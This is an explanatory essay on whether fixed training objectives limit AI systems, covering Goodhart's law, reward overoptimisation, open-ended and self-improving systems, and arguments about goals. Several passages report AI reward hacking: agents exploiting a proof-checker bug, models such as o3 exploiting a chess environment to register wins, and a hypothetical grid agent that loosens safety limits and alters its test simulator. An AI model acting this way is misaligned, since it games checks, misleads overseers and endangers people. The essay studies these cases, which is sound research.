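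The two networks produced practically identical pictures in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The copy formed the skull from a patchwork of irregular shapes that became symmetrical only in the final layer. The networks also responded differently when a single weight was varied. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while in the copy such changes distorted the whole picture.

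Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and mention that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese every time. If large models do have this problem, they might do well on familiar tasks but struggle to learn new ones, or to extend ideas into areas with little training data.

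The two networks do equally well on the score they were trained on, so any harm lies in what the copy could learn next. It's also hard to say how much of the difference comes from the fixed target, because the networks developed in different ways. The Picbreeder network grew from a simpler one, people selected its ancestors, and its weights changed by random mutation. The copy had its full size from the start and learned by gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues expect a single fixed objective to cause fracturing under other methods too, but they do not claim that gradient descent always causes it or that Picbreeder's search is superior.

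Large language models also learn by gradient descent, and they have produced new results at the edge of human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. If the models' representations are fractured, this may make such work harder, but it evidently does not prevent it.

Two researchers from the 2025 study, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since helped to test a remedy. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network, called a unified factored organizer, that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network's training score depends on both how well it performs its task and how well the second network can reconstruct its activity. This favours regular representations because regular patterns are easier to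 compress. With the addition, a network trained by gradient descent to draw the butterfly developed visibly more orderly internal patterns.

The researchers also tried the method on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 96. A small model can memorise its training examples long before it learns to solve new ones. In one ordinary run, it fitted the examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve at least 99% of the unseen problems. The median run with the second network reached that level in about a twelfth as many steps as the median ordinary run, excluding the work of training the second network.

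Sheppard and colleagues conclude that good representations may not require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. The score the second network contributes changes as that network learns, but by a procedure the researchers set in advance. If the result holds for large models, a better training objective could fix much of what Kumar's team attributed to training on a single target.

### When every attempt gets full marks

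A score also stops guiding a system that has reached the top of it. GRPO trains a language model by comparing its answers to the same problem, so a group of eight wrong answers teaches the model nothing. Eight correct answers are no more use, because the average is then 1 and each answer's advantage over it is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, but programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

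If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all eight answers get the same score with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.5 this is less than 1%, so nearly every group of answers is useful. It rises to 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99, so the model can learn from fewer groups as it gets better at its training problems.

Researchers call this *saturation*. The model loses no ability, since it is getting everything right. Saturation can even indicate that J(s) has reached J\*, as when a pupil who knows arithmetic perfectly gets 100% in an arithmetic test. But a model with a perfect score may still have much to learn that the score doesn't measure, such as how to find shorter proofs. Finer scoring can restore differences in score, as Samuel's did by favouring quicker wins. Harder problems can do the same, whether people supply them or the system generates its own.

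Self-play in chess has largely avoided saturation because a program's opponent improves as it does, whereas a fixed set of test questions does not get harder. Genewein and colleagues expect the saturation of tests to become a serious obstacle, which they call the *evaluation problem*. Developers need tests to decide which changes improve a system, but AI systems are saturating new tests faster and faster. Once a system is better than people, developers can't use human answers as the standard for judging its own, and human judges may be too slow or too few to mark them.

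Genewein and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. One is to automate test writing, for example by having systems compete or set each other problems. The other is to use goals with no obvious ceiling, such as general scientific progress, but these give feedback rarely, which makes evaluation slow and noisy. No one yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond the human level, and without one, progress could stall.

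The difficulty of evaluating work varies a great deal between fields. A referee who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate however brilliant the play, and a computer can check a proof that no human could have found. It is much harder to judge whether a business strategy or a history book is better than the best human work. Evaluation is therefore likely to hold systems back most in fields where good work is hard to recognise.

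### When the score is a proxy

Optimising for an imperfect test can make a system behave in ways its makers did not want, which is worse than the lack of progress that follows when a test is exhausted. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. When the agents struggled, one discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

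The organisers wanted proofs, but the score measured what the checker accepted. A measurable objective that stands in for what people want is called a *proxy*. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of a language model's answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as a score. Gao and his colleagues used one large reward model in place of people, so that they could score as many answers as they liked. They trained other reward models on its scores and used these as proxies.

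In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d measure how far this selection shifts the answers from those the model would usually give. For best-of-n sampling, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao's team found that the true score, measured from its starting value, followed the curve

true score = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, where the true score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At d = 4 the whole gain has gone.

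| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The values of a and b are only illustrative, and nobody would sample 24 million answers to one question. But in this example, moderate selection improves performance a lot before further selection harms it. The proxy score keeps rising because the best of a larger batch scores higher on average, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would see steady improvement.

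The language model is the same in every row of the table, because best-of-n sampling does not change its weights. Its 22,000 answers include excellent ones that a better judge could pick out. The true score falls because the procedure increasingly selects answers that the proxy overrates, not because the model has lost capability. By contrast, training on correct answers narrowed what Yue and colleagues' mathematics model could do. As training went on, the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts, even though the checker recognised every correct final answer.

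### How far can a proxy be pushed?

Whether more optimisation eventually does harm depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose the true quality of essays in a contest is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The marker scores them correctly, except that one in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it 100 whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 essays will almost always be good, with an average quality of about 9. The highest-scoring of 10,000 will almost certainly contain the phrase, so its average quality will be about 5, the same as an essay picked at random. If the phrase occurs only in terrible essays, the winner among 10,000 will almost certainly be terrible.

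Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on mathematical work that shows when optimising a proxy stops helping, for certain families of probability distributions. The effect depends on how often extreme errors occur compared with extremely good results. If extremely good results are more common, optimising the proxy continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases, performance on what people want gets worse without limit while the proxy improves.

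Maier and colleagues argue that training would fall short of a goal even if people could state it perfectly. A model of limited size can't represent every possible strategy, it learns from limited examples, and training stops before finding the best settings. They infer that general-purpose AI will always pursue something slightly different from what its developers intended. Since nobody can calculate in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

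The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. A system can become very capable despite small errors in training, as AlphaZero's imperfect but superhuman chess shows. The errors that matter are harmful ones, and Maier and colleagues call it only "plausible" that these will dominate by default. Developers can also compare a proxy with careful human judgements during training, even if they can't predict where performance will peak. This works only as long as people can tell good results from bad ones, which is the evaluation problem again.

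A theorem in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concerns how much a proxy must convey about what people want. It applies to objectives that score outcomes, and ignores how the system brought them about. The agent in the theorem knows its environment completely and chooses whatever strategy scores highest on the proxy. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V. This threshold lies between the low value people could expect if the agent pursued an arbitrary goal and the higher value of an agent that knows nothing and so achieves nothing. For the agent to reach at least V on average, the proxy must contain at least

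D/p

bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. D measures how far V lies above q, a figure slightly higher than the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal:

D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

The division by p accounts for the alternatives the proxy must identify. If the agent can attain a particular good outcome only one time in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million good outcomes before the agent can expect to attain one. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which would be feasible. Marklund's team argue that realistic figures are far larger. In their example of an agent that maintains a company's software,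 describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who doesn't want their house to burn down on Monday doesn't want it to burn down on Tuesday either. A second theorem puts outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The researchers argue that this grouping hardly reduces the information needed if similar outcomes are also attainable in the same circumstances. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work, so the theorem shows that catastrophe follows from certain conditions, but not that any actual system meets them.

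Under these conditions, the harm comes from the agent's ability. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns. It could then alter the simulator so that its code still passed, and it would score well until the grid had a catastrophic blackout.

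A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, supports using imperfect proxies in moderation. However little information people can supply, some proxy containing no more than that will improve on the do-nothing agent, provided an agent does not optimise the proxy too hard. This requires only that some of the equally uninformed strategies would turn out better than others. The true score would then rise and later fall as optimisation increases, much like the curve Gao's team measured.

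Letting the system change its objective would not by itself remove the problem, because the theorem concerns how much information the objective contains about what people want. People add some of that information each time they notice a mistake and correct the proxy, but a machine that rewrites its own objective without consulting anyone adds none.

Maier and colleagues mention experiments in which reasoning models had to beat a chess engine. Models such as OpenAI's o3 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once they had concluded that they could not win legally. They were too weak at chess to beat the engine. Their fixed objective did not make them worse at chess, and a faultless scoring system would not have made them good enough to win.

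*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to fake success. In another, an algorithm designed quantum-optics experiments that had seemed impossible. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both kinds of surprise, and that researchers can use it if they set precise objectives and check the results rigorously. The game-playing system could raise its score without doing what its designers wanted, but physicists can test a proposed experiment by building it.

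## Does letting a system change its tasks or its tests remove the limit?

Optimisers often stall because they run out of useful tasks or because their tests are flawed. Researchers have responded by building systems that invent new tasks, rewrite their own code or replace the programs that judge them. Many hope such systems will eventually improve indefinitely, as science and technology seem to.

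### What makes a system open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define this kind of endless invention relative to an observer, who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and uses the ones seen so far to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the artifact produced at time T from those produced up to time t, and let E[ ] be the average over any randomness in the system.

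The system shows *novelty* if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, something harder to predict is always still to come. The system is *learnable* if, for every T and any two earlier times t < t′,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so an observer who has seen more of the past always predicts better. An *open-ended system* meets both conditions for a given observer.

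A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns how often each shade appears, and after that no future picture is harder to predict than any other. If the television keeps switching to random new channels, each with its own kind of static, every switch brings something new. But earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable.

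Even a simple random process can meet these conditions. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right along a line after each toss of a fair coin. After t tosses, the best prediction of its position after T tosses is its current position, and the average squared error is T − t. This error grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so the counter's movement is open-ended by the definition, although nobody would call it inventive. The definition leaves the observer to choose a measure of error that reflects what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must fix this measure in advance, because otherwise the observer could ignore the system and find novelty in artifacts of its own making.

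Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition, such a system would do a wide range of tasks better than any person can, so it would need solutions that people don't already have. People find new solutions by continually guessing, testing and building on the results. A model trained on a fixed collection of text doesn't do this, and an observer who had learned the whole collection would eventually find nothing new in its output. Hughes and colleagues accept that some dataset could in principle contain everything a superhuman system needs, but they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because what is new depends on what the system has already produced.

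This is a good reason to expect a superhuman system to learn from fresh experience, but it doesn't show that the system must keep learning forever. It could surpass everyone at every present task and then stop improving. The argument also doesn't count against fixed objectives. AlphaGo, the first open-ended system on Hughes and colleagues' list, always had the same objective, to win at Go. They treat the successive strategies it learned as its artifacts, and each could surprise players who had studied the earlier ones. Go has a finite number of positions, so the surprises can't continue forever, but the definition allows for systems that are open-ended only over some period. On their account, AlphaGo lacks breadth, since self-play at one game cannot produce science that combines ideas from different fields.

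### Systems that make their own tasks

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a program that invents tasks as it learns, in an attempt to supply some of that breadth. Each task is a landscape that a simulated two-legged robot has to cross, which can include stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. The program keeps a list of landscapes, each paired with a neural network that controls a robot there. The list begins with flat ground and a network with random weights.

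POET makes new landscapes by randomly altering those on which a robot has made enough progress. It rejects any that are too hard or too easy for the current robots, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest. Each landscape has its own network controlling the robot. POET improves this network by testing many slightly altered copies and moving its settings towards those of the copies that scored well. It also periodically tries the networks on each other's landscapes, and replaces a landscape's network if another scores higher there. A network that climbs stairs clumsily can therefore be replaced by one that learned a better gait among stumps.

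An earlier system, which generated mazes, kept a new maze only if an existing program could solve it. POET also keeps a landscape that no robot can cross yet, if one seems likely to learn how. According to Hughes and colleagues, its robots eventually crossed landscapes that robots could not learn to cross by training on them directly.

The reward is the same everywhere. At each step a robot receives −100 if it falls, and otherwise

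130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × torque applied

POET's designers argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will lead to a machine that writes poetry. They conclude that environments must change, "including ultimately the reward function". Their experiment, like the hide-and-seek experiments, supports changing the environment. It can't show that the reward must also change, because the designers kept the reward function fixed.

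POET can vary only a few features of a landscape, so it will stop making progress once its robots can cross every landscape it can generate. Such a system's progress is also hard to measure. *Enhanced POET* (2020) notes that researchers had no general measure of open-ended progress when they tested the original POET.

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, has a far larger supply of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), each task combines a game, a simulated three-dimensional world and sometimes other players. The agent receives a reward only when it satisfies the game's goal. It may get several attempts at a task. The world resets between attempts but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use the first attempt to find out how things work.

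Hughes and colleagues put the number of possible tasks at 25 billion. Training favours the tasks from which the agent is likely to learn most. The agent kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Adding tasks or enlarging the network let the agent cope with a wider range of worlds, without any change to the rule for giving rewards.

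Counting tasks can greatly exaggerate their variety. There are 8.1 billion multiplication problems with two five-digit numbers, but a pupil who has learned long multiplication can do them all. A system that makes its own tasks will keep learning only if the new tasks require new skills.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

POET and AdA change what a system practises on, but people still design how it learns. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that could rewrite all of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it.

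A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program)

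The machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching has a higher expected utility than keeping its present one. This comparison accounts for later improvements, because keeping the present program includes the option of finding a better replacement later. If waiting had a higher expected utility, the proof could not exist, provided that the axioms are consistent.

The machine can even rewrite u, but only if it proves that the new version is better by the standard of the old one. Suppose u counts chess wins. The machine could adopt a new score that also rewards control of the centre if it proved that this would lead to more wins, but it could not adopt one that rewarded losing. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI that includes the proposal, describes the original goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function".

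One such function could make a Gödel machine much more or much less capable. In Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a hundred years to solve a hard problem might spend the first ten building faster hardware. Another machine, whose reward came from repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Both would be serving the goal people gave them. The second example shows that a machine with a fixed objective can lose abilities that its environment doesn't reward.

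The need for proof is a more general obstacle, because a Gödel machine must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, hardly anyone can prove that a change to a complicated program will be useful.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to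 the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on changes to real software projects. The original agent solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from better tools and methods, such as replacing a single passage instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

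Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not lead to better modifications, and progress soon slowed. The other always modified the latest working agent instead of drawing on the archive, so a bad change held back everything that followed. In the full system, scores along the line of agents leading to the best one twice dropped below a parent's score before rising higher. All three versions worked towards the same test scores, so the experiment shows the value of changing the method of improvement and keeping old versions under a fixed objective.

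The agents' improvements carried over to a test they had not evolved on, so they had not simply learned the quirks of one test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as many tasks as the original. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the original's 20.0%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same model.

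A later system called Hyperagents can edit both its agents and the procedure it uses to modify them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine. When deciding where to search, it considers how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. Both systems still relied on fixed tests.

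### Systems that replace their judges

In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the programs that evaluate an agent's work. Its goal is to improve agents at tasks such as writing research papers, where no automatic test can measure quality directly.

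The system divides its search into periods called epochs. During each epoch, one fixed evaluator judges all the agents. Meanwhile, the system evolves rival evaluators and tests them on examples with trustworthy verdicts, such as proofs people have already graded. If a rival has the best score at the end of the epoch, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system deletes every result that depended on the old one so that it doesn't mix two standards.

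Scores based on few tests are unreliable, so the system uses a cautious estimate, for example one that leaves only a 5% chance that the true success rate is lower. An evaluator that is right in 9 of 10 cases gets about 0.64, and one that is right in 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. The second ranks higher even though its raw success rate is lower.

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks. The system evaluated its coding agents' work with both the benchmark's own tests and a reviewer that evolved during the search. The comparison system combined the Huxley–Gödel Machine with Hyperagents and kept its evaluation method fixed. Both searched with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using little reasoning for the coding itself. The table gives success rates on tasks that neither system saw during its search.

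| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple agent | Fixed evaluation | Evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two searches performed about equally well after the same amount of computation, but the one with fixed evaluation then stopped finding better agents. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reviewer evolving and how much from having a second opinion at all.

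Paper writing is a cleaner comparison, since both systems used an AI reviewer and only one let it evolve. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by the writer trained under a fixed reviewer and 38.8% by the writer trained under an evolving one, with about the same amount of search. However, the strictest reviewer on the panel accepted only 1% of the first writer's papers and 2% of the second's. No people judged the papers, so the result shows that the second writer was better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but its papers may or may not have been better.

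Results on olympiad mathematics were mixed. With about the same amount of search, both systems' provers averaged 3.73 marks out of 7. A longer search with evolving graders reached 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a fixed, human-designed procedure. The panel that gave these marks included one of the evolved graders, and without it the scores were almost equal, at 4.03 and 4.08. The human-designed procedure also earned full marks more often.

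Iacob and colleagues tested what happens when a system changes evaluators but keeps the old results. The ranking of agents hardly moved, because judgements by the old standard outweighed the new ones. The old test can therefore still determine what a system does after the system has adopted a new one.

Changing the test also helped to correct a bias. One of the fixed system's reviewers accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. In the evolving system, each new reviewer was rewarded for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known verdicts. This partly addresses the problem of proxies, because a writer that learns to exploit one reviewer's weakness may lose the benefit when the next reviewer arrives. However, somebody first had to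 notice the difference in acceptance rates and judge it to be a bias.

### The outermost rule

Each of these designs lets a system change something that earlier systems held constant, but each also contains a fixed rule that affects what the system keeps.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | landscapes and walking strategies | reward formula, filter for difficulty, features a landscape can have |
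| AdA | tasks and the agent's strategy | reward for satisfying a goal, range of possible tasks |
| Gödel machine | potentially all its software | initial utility function, as the standard for the first rewrite |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agents' code | programming tests, rules for the archive |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | the agents' code and their evaluators | examples with known verdicts, rule for replacing evaluators |

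Making the outermost rule editable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the Red Queen system could also rewrite its rule for replacing evaluators. If a further rule determined which rewrites it kept, that rule would now be the outermost one. If the current rule were used to judge its replacement, as in a Gödel machine, the first rule would constrain all its successors. With no rule, changes would accumulate at random, and there would be no reason to expect the system to improve.

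In one sense the objective was fixed all along, but a fixed rule need not set a fixed target. POET's filter might reject a staircase as too hard today, accept it next week and reject it as too easy next month. Novelty search also has a fixed formula whose scores change as the search goes on. By contrast, a perfect strategy for winning at chess today will still be perfect tomorrow. When a rule's results depend on what the system has already done, there may be no highest score J\* at which improvement must stop.

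The word "objective" can be defined so broadly that it covers everything. For any process, one can write a rule that scores 1 for whatever the process does and 0 for anything else. A falling stone maximises such a score, and so does a person, however often their aims change. If every fixed rule counts as a fixed objective, the claim that fixed objectives limit machines applies equally to people, and to capable and incapable machines alike.

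The word "fixed" is still useful if one says which process it applies to and for how long. A Red Queen coding agent faces a fixed reviewer during an epoch and a changing one over the whole search, but the examples used to choose reviewers stay the same throughout. Those examples can impose a ceiling, because the best a reviewer can do on them is agree with every known verdict. This is one reason Iacob and colleagues also reward reviewers for rejecting work that earlier reviewers wrongly accepted. The outermost rule in chess is just as fixed, but its ceiling is much further away because it measures something different.

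### What a fixed program can produce

A stronger argument would apply to every fixed rule, whatever it measured. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) offer a theorem of this kind in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*. They model an open-ended intelligence as a series of formal systems, each with its own language and axioms. Later systems can settle questions that earlier ones could not. Let Hₙ be the history of the series up to its nth extension, and let K again be Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

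Suppose a fixed program generates this history from a fixed starting state, with no input from outside. Anyone could then reproduce Hₙ from the program, the starting state and the number n, so

K(Hₙ) ≤ K(program and starting state) + 2 log₂ n + constant

Now suppose that each extension adds at least c bits of information that no short program could work out from the earlier history, after a small allowance for the cost of encoding. Then

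K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + cn

The second quantity grows steadily with n while the first barely grows, so the two statements eventually contradict each other. If the program and starting state contain a million bits and each extension adds one bit, the contradiction appears after roughly a million extensions. Under the theorem, a fixed, closed system therefore cannot produce this kind of novelty forever.

Hegelich and colleagues' proof is valid, but it assumes that every extension adds new information, which they call persistent algorithmic novelty. They show that a steady average rate of new information would also be enough. The novelty assumption is close to the conclusion itself, because a closed program can only work out its future from its past. They accept that the assumption may not hold in real systems.

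Information in this sense is also a poor measure of achievement. A short program can list every theorem that follows from the usual axioms of mathematics by checking all possible proofs in order of length. The first million theorems on the list contain little information beyond the program and the number one million. A million coin tosses contain about a million bits, but nobody would learn much from them.

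Hegelich and colleagues discuss a related point Schmidhuber made in 2000, that a very short program can run every possible program by alternating among them. It runs the first for one step, then the first and second for another step each, then the first three, and so on. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs, so the output includes every text that any program could write. A fixed rule evidently does not prevent a machine from producing endless complexity.

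Hegelich and colleagues reply that listing everything is not intelligence, because the program never picks out what is worth having. They argue that picking out one possible path takes information that the short program does not contain. This is true of some paths, such as a particular series of coin tosses. But given enough time, a short program could pick out a perfect chess strategy by searching every line of play. The selection would come from the rules of chess and a great deal of computation. So Ashby's observation that generating answers is easier than selecting them does not imply that a fixed rule cannot select well.

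The theorem applies to any closed system that follows a fixed program, even one programmed to revise its goals, so it isn't specifically about objectives. Hegelich and colleagues argue separately that performance under a fixed purpose must level off, because more experience can't raise it above some maximum. That maximum is the ceiling J\*, and their argument doesn't show that it is low.

They apply the theorem to people too, since every brain is finite, and say that joining several finite minds together does not remove the limit. Their solution is for individuals to draw on outside information, including records that other minds have left. This does not require them to change their goals. A robot with a fixed objective and a working camera also receives outside information all the time.

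## Must a general intelligence be able to change its goals?

A robot with a camera can keep correcting its beliefs about the world, but it can't correct a fixed final goal. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), argues that a machine with a fixed goal could never be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one that thinks as people do. He uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people and machines can create explanations only by making guesses and criticising them.

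His argument has three premises:

1. AI systems such as chess programs have improved by narrowing what they consider to whatever is likely to lead to a fixed goal.
2. A thinking mind has no predetermined objective, because objectives are ideas that it creates and revises as it searches.
3. Forcing a mind to serve a single aim makes it worse at overcoming difficulties that nobody foresaw.

Deutsch concludes that people can't build an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting continuation over the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can do none of these things, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what enables it to play chess.

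### Chess, prehistory and unforeseen difficulties

Deutsch writes that all the effort that ever made AIs more capable went into narrowing their potential thoughts. The history of chess programs partly supports this. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, as the claim would suggest, but its designers also removed a restriction by not giving it a list of features to look for. Language models are a counterexample, because developers improved them largely by training bigger models on more text, on almost every subject people write about, while the rule for scoring predictions stayed the same.

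Deutsch supports the claim about objectives with Popper's view that there is no criterion of truth. Mathematicians can check a proof mechanically, but nobody has a procedure that certifies an explanation as correct. A search for explanations can still have a fixed aim. A detective has no such procedure, yet she may want to know who committed a murder throughout her investigation, while changing her mind about the suspects, the motive and even what counts as evidence. To rule out fixed objectives, Deutsch needs the final aim to be revisable, but his examples could equally be changes of subgoal. He does identify a practical difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to write a rule that scores explanations by quality.

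His evidence that a single aim impairs a mind comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, people were mentally capable of innovating but hardly ever did. Their cultures trained them so thoroughly to conform that everyone had the same aspiration, to avoid punishments and get rewards. Creativity forced into such a "monomaniacal channel" could not solve unexpected problems.

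Even if this account of prehistory is right, it is evidence against only one kind of fixed objective, the kind that penalises novelty, because those cultures rewarded conformity and punished new ideas. A tribe that rewarded whoever found the best way to store food would also give its members a single aspiration, but innovation would help them achieve it. In the hide-and-seek experiments, the seekers got past an obstacle that no designer had put there, the hiders' locked ramps, while their reward stayed the same. But they needed many millions of games, and Deutsch could fairly reply that a person would be expected to cope sooner.

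Another part of his essay weakens the claim that a fixed goal prevents a machine from thinking certain thoughts. He argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory, because any universal computer can emulate any other. By the same principle, a machine with a fixed goal could emulate a thinker who revises its goals, and it would have reason to do so whenever the results were useful. A fixed goal affects which thoughts the machine has reason to pursue, but it doesn't make any thought permanently impossible.

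More recently, Deutsch has put even more weight on the choice of aims. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He was responding to a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future model, GPT-8, solves the problem of quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

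A model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist asked it to would not have chosen the problem, but it would still have done something no physicist has managed. If general intelligence is defined to include choosing one's own motivations, then a machine with a fixed goal lacks it however many problems it solves, and calling the machine unintelligent in this sense doesn't show that there is anything it can't do.

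### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a given end. This definition does not include the choice of aims. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, an agent's level of intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. A machine might be far more intelligent than any person, and its only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

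Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life to suit his preferences.

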